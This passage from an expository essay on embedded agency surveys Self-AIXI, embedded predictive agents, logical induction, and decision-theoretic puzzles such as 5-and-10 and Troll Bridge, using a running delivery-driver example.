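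Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replace most of the planning with learning in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a mixture ξ of possible environments and a separate mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. After each action a, it multiplies the weight of every policy π in the mixture by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h), so policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight. To choose, it takes the action that maximises

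Q(h, a) = expected value of [r + γ × V(h, a, e)]

where r is the next reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V is the value of behaving from then on as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI optimises a single step and forecasts the rest.

This can be enough because the forecasts improve. The action with the highest Q-value is at least as good as what the self-model predicted the agent would do. That action enters the history, the self-model learns to predict similar ones, and the next choice improves on a better forecast. MuZero, a game-playing program, similarly trains a network to predict the results of its own search. In Catt and colleagues' experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

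They also prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the value of full planning shrinks to zero under two conditions. Self-AIXI's own policy must be in the mixture, a form of the grain-of-truth condition. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that its shortfall from the best possible value is not much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes.

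The delivery driver example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the driver faces the same choice every day and wrongly expects to take the highway out of habit. It never buys a pass, so it never gets the evidence that would correct this expectation. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition fails only in exotic cases, but the example suggests that it can also fail when an agent starts out pessimistic enough about itself.

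An agent that occasionally acts at random would eventually buy a pass and see what it does. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use random exploration to prove, without the off-policy condition, that Self-AIXI comes within any chosen margin of optimal in the long run. They also define an agent that has no separate self-model. It learns to predict the total reward that follows each action, which already reflects its later choices.

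Catt and colleagues left open whether any suitable class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own. Wyeth and colleagues, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), construct such a class using a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. They add that, on one definition of Q, Self-AIXI is a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment, so if it plays against its twin, it learns nothing about what the twin will do from its own decision to cooperate.

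### Universes that contain the agent

An agent can connect the two kinds of belief by predicting its actions and observations together. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier exposition of AIXI, mentions the idea of treating actions as random variables and conditioning on them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a full theory on it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs over "universes". A universe λ describes both the agent and its surroundings, using a joint probability distribution over everything the agent does and observes.

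The agent starts with a weight w(λ) for each universe, and its overall prediction ρ is the weighted average. This prediction splits into two parts. The self-model ρ(a | h) gives the probability of the agent's next action, and the environment model ρ(e | h, a) gives the probability of the next observation once the action is known. The agent updates its weights twice per step, by the same rule:

- after an action, w(λ) is multiplied by λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)
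- after an observation, w(λ) is multiplied by λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, suppose the agent considers four universes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before the agent conditions on its own choice, it considers the other player equally likely to cooperate or defect. Conditioning on its own cooperation rules out the bottom row and doubles the weights in the top row, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.8. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and defecting is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player would give each universe a weight of 0.25. It would value cooperating at 0.4 and defecting at 0.6, so it would defect.

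Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent if the weights factor in this way into one part for the policy and one for the environment. Any difference between the two agents therefore comes from correlations in the prior. They measure these correlations by the logarithm of the ratio of w(λ) to the product of the separate weights. With logarithms to base 2, the value is log(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.68 bits for a universe in which the players match and −1.32 bits for one in which they don't. The average weighted by the prior, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between the policy and the environment.

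They expect such correlations mainly because agents often share an origin, as copies of one program do, or arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. A prior that gives more weight to simple universes also gives more weight to similar agents, since a description of two identical agents needs to include their program only once. The score also measures the effect on a standard upper bound on total prediction error. In the example, the correlated prior lowers the bound from 2 bits to 1.32 if the players match, and raises it to 3.32 if they don't. The correlated prior never predicts worse than the separated one when averaged over universes using the agent's own weights. But because this average assumes those weights, it gives no reason to think that they are right.

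The agent can use these beliefs in several ways. An "embedded best response" plans all its future actions optimally against the environment model and ignores the self-model. A one-step planner chooses only the next action optimally and uses the self-model to predict the rest, like Self-AIXI but with correlated beliefs. Planners that look k steps ahead fall between these two. Once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, planning another k steps on top of it amounts to planning 2k steps ahead, and repeating this process extends the planning further. Under further assumptions, these planners all approach full planning.

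Both versions condition on the next action rather than the whole policy. Meulemans and colleagues found conditioning on the whole policy hard to formalise in their setting. They prefer evidential to causal reasoning because it allows new ways to cooperate and because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. The second reason is a matter of convenience. Neither reason answers the usual objection to evidential theory, and an embedded agent whose prior linked stroking kittens to the parasite would presumably avoid stroking them.

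Wyeth and Hutter study a similar agent, "joint AIXI", in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It predicts actions and observations with one universal mixture, but its planning is harder to compute than any hypothesis in that mixture. None of its hypotheses therefore describes its own behaviour, and it fails to learn from some sequences of actions.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

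Some philosophers hold that an agent cannot coherently deliberate about what to do while assigning probabilities to what it will do. This view is known as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and its best-known defenders are Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) examines two of their arguments. The first assumes that a probability is a rate at which the agent would bet. Suppose the driver prefers the back road by an amount worth $1, and someone offers a ticket for $6 that pays $10 if the driver takes the highway. The driver should buy it, take the highway and come out $3 ahead. A ticket that costs 60 cents and pays $1 has the same odds, but the driver should decline it because the 40-cent gain would not make up for taking the worse road. The driver's willingness to bet therefore depends on the size of the gain and on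 how much it likes each road, and does not reveal a probability.

The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless. To compare two roads, the driver needs to know how good taking each one would be, but not how likely it is to take either.

Rabinowicz finds the case for the thesis unconvincing, and thinks that even if it were true, it would matter less to decision theory and game theory than its supporters believe. The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure people's beliefs about their own choices. A large bet on whether someone will be asleep by midnight would also affect whether they are, yet people have reasonable opinions about their bedtimes. Levi disagreed with Rabinowicz on both counts in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

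Alan Hájek goes further than Rabinowicz in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He rebuts arguments from agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and suggests several uses for probabilities over one's options. Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), replies that Hájek has missed the most plausible version of the thesis and a real puzzle behind it. A driver who takes the highway out of habit on nine afternoons out of ten faces this puzzle. If the driver treats today's route as something to forecast, they seem to give up a choice that is theirs to make, but if they ignore their record, they seem to be fooling themselves. A blog post, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), proposes the weaker claim that complete information about a free agent and its situation will not always be enough to predict its choice, even if the agent does not decide at random.

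The formal models take different positions on this, and most of them treat the present action differently from later ones:

| Agent | Probability for the action it is choosing | Later actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Not needed | Assumed optimal |
| Sequential causal | Not needed | Fixed by a plan it will keep to |
| Action-conditioned evidential | Must be above zero | Fixed by a plan it will keep to |
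| Policy-conditioned evidential | Must be above zero | Fixed by the plan, and used as evidence |
| Self-AIXI | Used only for learning afterwards | Predicted from experience |
| Embedded best response | Must be above zero | Assumed optimal |
| One-step embedded planner | Must be above zero | Predicted from experience |

Levi and Spohn's thesis is about options under deliberation, so on a narrow reading it leaves room for predictions of later choices. Self-AIXI nearly complies with it, because it never uses the probability of its present action when choosing. The evidential models conflict with the thesis more directly, but they only need each option to have a nonzero probability, which is less than a forecast. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the agent's initial probability of cooperating was 0.5. If it were 0.9, with the same 0.8 chance of a match after either move, each option would keep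 its value. If an action had probability zero, the agent couldn't say what it would lead to. Meulemans and colleagues point out that including one universe in which everything happens at random prevents this, since every finite history then remains possible.

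## How do the models represent learning?

Self-AIXI and the embedded agents learn by shifting weight among a fixed collection of hypotheses. This method, the Bayesian mixture, is the standard way to represent learning about the world. It assumes that the agent can work out what every hypothesis predicts, so it doesn't represent learning about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method that covers mathematics too, by treating beliefs as prices in a market.

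### Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian mixture starts from a hypothesis class, here a set of possible environments. Each environment ν gives a probability to every observation, and each has a positive prior weight w(ν). The weights add up to 1. After history h and action a, the mixture predicts observation e with probability

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

where w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν. When e arrives, the agent updates the weights by the same rule as the embedded agents, so environments that expected e gain weight.

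Suppose the delivery driver's radio is broken, so the driver must pick a road without a traffic report and learns only in the evening whether the highway was clear. The driver considers three hypotheses, under which the highway is clear each day with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, whatever happened on other days. Each starts with a weight of 1/3. If the true probability is 0.7 and the record is typical, the weights change as follows:

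| Record so far | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.7 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 clear day | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.553 |
| 7 clear days in 10 | 0.023 | 0.298 | 0.679 | 0.631 |
| 70 clear days in 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.700 |

The back road is worth 0.6, so by the tenth day the driver has switched to the highway.

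The forecast converges because the average includes the true hypothesis, with a prior weight of one third. The mixture therefore assigns any record at least one third of the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. A record's surprisal, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by its assigned probability, so the mixture's surprisal can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, however many days pass. The first day's forecast of 0.5 contributes about 0.12 bits to this excess on average. If the forecast stayed wrong by a fixed amount, the excess would eventually pass the bound, so the errors must shrink. In general, the bound is log₂(1 / w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

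If the truth is not in the class, there is no such allowance. Sometimes this does little harm. If the highway is clear 80% of the time, the driver settles on 0.7, the nearest hypothesis, and still takes the right road. But suppose the highway alternates daily between clear and jammed. Over each pair of days, the hypotheses of 0.3 and 0.7 each give the record a probability of 0.21, and the hypothesis of 0.5 gives it 0.25. After 100 days, the hypothesis of 0.5 has 99.97% of the weight. The driver is almost certain that every day is a coin toss and takes the back road, which yields 0.6 a day. A driver who noticed the alternation would average 0.8.

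The weights may also never settle. Suppose the class contains only 0.3 and 0.7, but whether the highway is clear each day is like the toss of a fair coin. The odds between the hypotheses then depend only on how many more clear days than jammed ones there have been. A lead of ten clear days puts the odds at about 4,800 to 1 in favour of 0.7. With a fair coin, leads of that size keep appearing in both directions, so the driver forever swings between being nearly certain of 0.7 and nearly certain of 0.3, although both are false.

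### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

An obvious remedy is a larger class of hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis, with more for simpler ones. In a common version, a program of length ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A program for strict alternation is very short, so this predictor would soon favour it. If the shortest program for the true environment is 200 bits long, the predictor's total excess surprise is at most about 200 bits.

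The choice of programming language affects the programs' lengths and therefore their weights. It changes the bound only by a constant, but the constant can be large enough to matter for early predictions. The predictor is also uncomputable, because some programs run forever without producing more output and no general method can identify them all.

AIXI combines this mixture with full planning. It chooses the action that achieves the maximum in

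V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, e)]

where the sum runs over the next observations e, and r is the reward that comes with e. The bound on surprise covers only the history that AIXI actually lives through. Like the driver who never buys a pass, it may never correct a false belief about an action it avoids.

### The grain of truth

The bound requires the true environment to have positive prior probability in the agent's hypothesis class, a condition that theorists call a grain of truth, or realizability. No computer program has a class that includes every computable environment, so a program can't guarantee the condition that way.

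Any computable predictor of clear and jammed days leaves at least one computable environment out of its class. That environment runs a copy of the predictor each morning and produces whichever outcome the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor therefore gives each actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so its total surprise grows by at least one bit a day and reaches at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 days. If the environment had a prior weight of one in a million, the total could never exceed 20 bits. Any positive weight leads to the same contradiction, so the environment is not in the predictor's class, even though it is computable because the predictor is. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, which makes the environment built from it uncomputable too.

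An opponent in a game can be this environment, since one player may win by doing what the other does not expect. Even a friendly opponent is a problem if it is as complex as the agent. An agent that considers every opponent program that takes at most a million steps per move needs far more than a million steps itself to average over their predictions. A second agent of the same kind needs just as many, so it is not among the programs the first agent considers. Raising the limit to a billion steps does not help, because both agents then need more than a billion. AIXI has the same problem, because it considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable.

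Without a grain of truth, good predictions are no longer guaranteed, but the predictions may still be good. A complex opponent may behave like a simple program, and a mixture can learn that behavior. The class that Wyeth and colleagues built with a reflective oracle restores the guarantee, but no computer can fully implement the oracle.

### From hypotheses to prices

A mixture of hypotheses can represent uncertainty about a coin toss but not about a distant digit of pi, because working out what each hypothesis predicts includes doing all of its arithmetic, which would determine the digit.

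Garrabrant and colleagues explain why Solomonoff's predictor fails if we list the sentences of arithmetic, write their truth values as a string of ones and zeros, and have it predict the next one. As the agent conditions on more and more axioms, the probability that the predictor gives to all of them together falls to zero, and its conditional probabilities may then become unreliable.

The model of learning starts with a market that trades shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and this price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A slow process also publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

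A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, given the prices so far. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Many shares never pay out, because neither the sentence nor its negation has a proof. The theory therefore values a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", which is any assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but A and B are each unprovable. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem is published, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

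A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk 50 cents a day until the theorem was proved, and then profit from every later purchase with certainty. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

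Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of publishing theorems. Their algorithm adds one trader each day from a list of all efficient traders. It caps each trader's losses, scales down the trades of those later in the list, and merges their orders into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Such prices exist because the merged trader's orders change continuously with prices, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. If any single trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, but its total gains are at most $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

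### How a trader moves the price of a digit

Suppose the claim for day n is that a certain binary digit of pi is 1, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. The theorem assumes that these digits are unpredictable, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite sequence of these claims in which the long-run share of true ones differs from one half. It does not prove this for pi.

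Suppose the market prices the day's claim at 40 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can buy a full share at any price up to 40 cents, a shrinking fraction of a share between 40 and 45 cents, and nothing above that, so that its orders vary continuously with the price. To stay within a budget, it never holds more than one share in total of claims that are still open, and it waits for old claims to be settled before buying more. Checking whether a claim has been settled could take too long, so each day the trader runs the check for only a limited number of steps and treats the claim as open if it gets no answer.

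About half of the trader's shares pay $1, because its buying rule is one of the rules that cannot beat the digits. A thousand shares bought at 40 cents cost $400 and return about $500. The trader never holds more than one dollar's worth of open claims, so its possible losses are limited while its profits can grow without limit. It would therefore exploit the market, which the criterion rules out, so prices of 40 cents or less can occur only finitely often. The same argument works for 49 or 49.9 cents, and a similar argument with a trader that sells shares covers prices that are too high. The price of each day's claim must therefore approach 50 cents. When someone later computes the digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1.

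This reasoning justifies the bettor in the opening example in valuing an unknown digit at 0.5, which classical theory could not do. It also shows that the process can be slow, because the trader may have to wait an enormously long time for one digit before it can buy a share in another.

### What the criterion guarantees

Similar arguments establish the other main properties. In each, the researchers describe a trader that would profit if the property failed.

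The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. The limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution, in which theorems have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. Sentences that are neither provable nor refutable keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Prices also reflect patterns long before the patterns are proved. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. As n grows, the price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, even if the program would not finish running on that input until long afterwards. The separate prices of the three outputs also come to add up to $1, whether or not anything is known about which one is right. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests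 that a player in the prisoner's dilemma that can read its opponent's program could consult the price of "the opponent cooperates" while it is still looking for a proof.

The calibration result is more qualified. Among claims priced near 80 cents, the share that turn out true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides every claim in a block. A price of 50 cents is right for each claim, but most of the claims so far are true after a large true block, and most are false after the next false block. For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning to the right value.

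A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A price well below 80 cents would make the sentence true and therefore underpriced, while a price of 80 cents or more would make it false and worthless. The prices of such sentences converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it. Today's prices also come to match today's expectation of later prices, so they don't imply that a belief will later be revised in a particular direction.

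### What it leaves open

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists several drawbacks of its algorithm. The guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on the speed of convergence. The algorithm also uses resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on, and its beliefs about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood may be unreliable.

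No algorithm can entirely remove the problem of speed. Suppose someone could compute, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. They could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the computed day. A non-theorem would eventually fail this check, because its price converges to less than $1. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems.

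The waste comes partly from the published algorithm's design. It tries out traders and prices by brute force, and there is no obvious way to direct it to one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

Their example of reasoning from a mathematical falsehood is to suppose that Fermat's last theorem is false. In 1993, a mathematician could give a sensible answer about elliptic curves when asked what would follow. Once there is a proof, the supposition contradicts the axioms, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Prices set before the proof may well imply a sensible answer, but no theorem guarantees it. This matters for decisions because an agent that runs a fixed program faces a similar question when it asks what would happen if it took an action that its program will not select.

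### Costs and starting points

| | Uncertain about | Cost of computing | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of a few hypotheses | Which hypothesis is true | Low if the hypotheses are simple | Yes |
| Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI | Which program produces the observations | Uncomputable | Yes, once someone picks a programming language |
| Logical inductor | Any sentence, including ones about computations and its own prices | Computable but impractical | None that the criterion singles out |

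A logical inductor can also predict observations if some of its sentences describe them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, it predicts sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor in the probabilities.

The last column matters to anyone who chooses policies from the prior standpoint. An agent with a mixture can know exactly what its original weights were, though they may have been poorly chosen. In counterfactual mugging, it can keep a copy of those weights and use them after tails to recover the value of $4,950 for paying.

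A logical inductor's first-day prices have no similar authority. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change the prices on any finite number of days, in any way, and still have a logical inductor. The logical induction criterion therefore does not require the first day's prices to be reasonable. The limiting prices form a probability distribution, but they give every theorem probability 1, so an agent that returned to them would have no uncertainty about a digit of pi. The algorithm also assigns fixed weights to its traders, but these determine how much each can bet and are not probabilities that anything is true.

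An agent could still pick a day in between and treat that day's prices as a prior. But a digit priced at 50 cents on that day may be worth nothing a week later. The choice of day can therefore decide which policy looks best, and the criterion does not favour one day over another.

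## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about its own choice?

An agent that does not randomise takes only one action in any decision problem. To choose well, it has to estimate the value of the actions it will not take. This becomes difficult once it can work out, or learn from experience, which action it will take. Its beliefs may contradict each other, or they may be false and never tested. The agent can sometimes prove a claim that is true only because it proved it.

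### An offer that no omniscient agent can answer

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A sure option pays 1/2. A contrary option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the sure option, and pays 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, does not randomise and always takes the option that is worth more. Because it is omniscient, it knows which option its own program will take.

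- If the program takes the sure option, the agent knows that the contrary option is worth 1. That is more than 1/2, so it takes the contrary option.
- If the program takes the contrary option, the agent knows that the contrary option is worth 0. That is less than 1/2, so it takes the sure option.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists. The problem is easy for an outside observer, who can see that a program gets 1/2 if it takes the sure option and 0 if it takes the contrary option, and that no program ever gets 1. But an agent that takes the sure option and knows the value of both options must believe that it is turning down an option worth 1, twice as much as the one it takes.

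The argument treats the value of the contrary option as fixed, as a causal agent would. An evidential agent instead evaluates that option conditional on taking it, and gets a value of 0. This avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't help an omniscient agent that takes the sure option, because that agent gives the contrary option probability 0, which leaves its conditional value undefined.

An agent cannot achieve low regret by learning from repeated offers. Regret is the difference between what the best single option would have paid and what the agent earned. Suppose the agent takes the sure option in a fraction x of the rounds, and so earns an average of x/2 per round. With the same offers, always taking the sure option would have paid 1/2 per round, and always taking the contrary option would have paid an average of x. The larger of these exceeds x/2 by at least 1/4 for every x, so the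 average regret per round never falls below 1/4.

An agent can achieve low regret if it has a source of random numbers that the offer cannot copy. Suppose it takes the contrary option with probability p, and a separate run of the program, with its own random numbers, determines that option's reward, which averages 1 − p. At p = 1/2 both options have an average reward of 1/2, so the agent has no regret and receives 1/2 a round on average. At p = 1/4 it receives more, 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625, but has reason to regret not taking the contrary option every time. Oesterheld and colleagues do not require randomisation because minimising regret can lower the rewards an agent gets. Their own standard depends only on the rewards received, and an agent that meets it learns to take the sure 1/2 almost every time.

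### Beliefs that nothing tests

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes how an agent that faces this choice every day could get it wrong forever. The agent uses a logical inductor's prices to calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 and given that it takes the $10, then takes the option with the higher expected payoff.

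Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the 10 would pay nothing. It uses a conditional contract, which is a bet that the market calls off if the agent does not take the 10. A trader can build this contract from ordinary shares by buying one share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" and selling 0.9 of a share in "the agent takes the 10". If the price of the first claim is 0.9 times the price of the second, the trade costs nothing. The trader gains 10 cents if the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing, and loses 90 cents if the agent takes the 10 and gets paid. If the agent takes the 5, both claims are false and no money changes hands.

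The wealthy trader buys enough of these contracts to make the 10 look worthless, and also bets, correctly, that taking the 5 pays 5. So the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets on the 10 are void and its bets on the 5 are accurate, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Nobody else has enough money to move the price back. The delivery driver is in a similar trap, wrongly expecting to take the highway out of habit and so never buying a pass.

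*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) finds a flaw in this example. The standard algorithm limits a trader's purchases according to how much the trader could lose in some plausible world. Here it is easy to prove that taking the 10 yields 10. Once this is proved, a bet on it cannot lose in any plausible world, so even a poor trader can buy an enormous number of shares and overwhelm the wealthy one. The post's author nevertheless suspects that any logical inductor can end up taking either amount if theorems appear in a suitably contrived order. A commenter on Garrabrant's post also notes that the example is only an illustration, and that the real concern is problems in which the agent cannot prove the consequences of its actions and has to generalise from experience.

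An agent that is somewhat uncertain about its own action can still make this mistake. The wealthy trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10, not if the market merely assigns some probability to it. The agent can also have bizarre beliefs about an action it rarely takes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path. It thinks that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. Going right therefore has a well-defined but very low value. The agent is making a mistake if that is its only reason for going left.

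### Exploration and its defects

The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking an action that does not look best in order to learn what it leads to. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. The wealthy trader's bets on the 10 then sometimes count, and the trader loses them. The agent learns what the 10 is worth and takes it in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

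The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it could otherwise treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take.

An agent that explores every action will eventually try something disastrous, and if it makes many different decisions, even a small ε leads to many bad actions. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) describes an idea of Garrabrant's for reducing this harm. If the agent explores on day k with probability 1/k, it keeps exploring forever, but explores only about 14 times in the first million days on average. However, it may never explore on a sparse set of days, such as days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a wealthy trader could restrict its false bets to those days. The full scheme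 therefore gives every efficiently computable set of days its own schedule, with a probability of exploring proportional to 1/k on the k-th day in the set, and weights the schedules so that the overall rate of exploration still falls to zero.

*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018) found that this scheme may fail if feedback arrives slowly, although according to a later note on the post, good feedback on some days is enough. Even when the scheme works, it only makes disasters rarer, and an agent may not survive one.

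A deeper problem is that exploratory actions, unlike ordinary ones, are unpredictable. Garrabrant shows why this matters with a Newcomb-like variant of the 5-and-10 problem, in which the agent keeps the money it takes but gets a much larger reward for being predicted to take the 5. The predictor has the same information as the agent and cannot foresee exploration. Suppose the reward is $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent will take the 5, and the agent switches to its less usual action 1% of the time.

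| | Reward for the prediction | Total if it takes the 5 | Total if it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that usually takes the 5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| Agent that usually takes the 10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

Whatever the agent usually does, its experiments show that taking the 10 pays $5 more, so it learns to take the 10. It then gets $11 on an ordinary day, when it could have had $104. The experiments accurately show what happens when the agent takes an action by surprise, but they provide no evidence of what would happen if it took that action reliably. For the same reason, an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an imitator of similar ability learns to defect. Its random defections look profitable because they do not affect what the imitator expects.

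Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example, in which an excellent judge of character interviews an applicant for a job as a security guard. The applicant might gain from a single theft on a whim, because the interviewer cannot foresee it, but would not get the job if they were the sort of person who steals.

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) finds two problems with the obvious response, which is to explore on a schedule that others can predict. If the agent can also predict the schedule, it knows which action it will take, and its beliefs about the other actions are again unreliable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who sees a cooperative experiment coming can defect, so the agent learns that cooperating leads to a bad outcome. The post instead proposes exploring over whole policies. The agent would choose among them early in its reasoning, when it cannot yet predict its own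 experiments but others, who think for longer, can.

### Löb's theorem

Agents that act on proofs about what their actions lead to are vulnerable to a different error, which depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

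Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because the statement sounds like a harmless expression of trust.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove P. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true. This is what L states, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

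Demski and Garrabrant use the theorem to make a reasonable-looking agent take the $5. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y". If it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

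If P is provable and the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5. This makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in classical logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the agent takes the 5. More thinking does not help, because P is true of this agent.

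In this simple case, an agent that checks shorter proofs first will take the 10, because the proof that taking it yields 10 is very short. In an equivalent problem whose payoffs are harder to compute, the misleading proof may be shorter. Theorists therefore add a "chicken rule", which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Unless its logic is inconsistent, the agent then cannot prove in advance what it will do, which blocks the misleading proof. Random exploration does much the same for an agent that learns.

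### The Troll Bridge argument

In the Troll Bridge problem, these remedies cause the failure. Abram Demski describes a version for an agent that uses a logical inductor in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), and credits the main ideas to a colleague named Sam. Each day the agent can stay on its side of a bridge and get 5, or cross and get 10. But if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Ideally, the agent would cross every day that it isn't exploring.

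Let C be the claim "if the agent crosses today, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that C has a proof and that the inductor has found it by the time the agent decides.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It must have crossed either because crossing looked best or because it was exploring.
4. Since the inductor has found the proof of C, it values crossing at about 0. Staying is worth 5, so crossing did not look best.
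5. The agent was therefore exploring, so the troll blew up the bridge and the agent got 0.
6. Dropping the second supposition, if the agent crosses, it gets 0, which is C. Dropping the first, if C has a proof that the inductor has found, C is true.
7. The agent's own logic can establish step 6. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove C.
8. The inductor finds this proof and values crossing at about 0, and the agent stays put except when it explores.

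Step 4 holds only once the inductor has run long enough for its prices to reflect proofs of this kind, so the conclusion applies from some day onwards. After that day, experience never contradicts C, because the agent does not cross on ordinary days and the bridge blows up on exploratory days.

Demski's agent chooses its policy using prices from a much earlier day, which only postpones the failure. That earlier day also moves forward as time passes, so its prices eventually reflect the proof.

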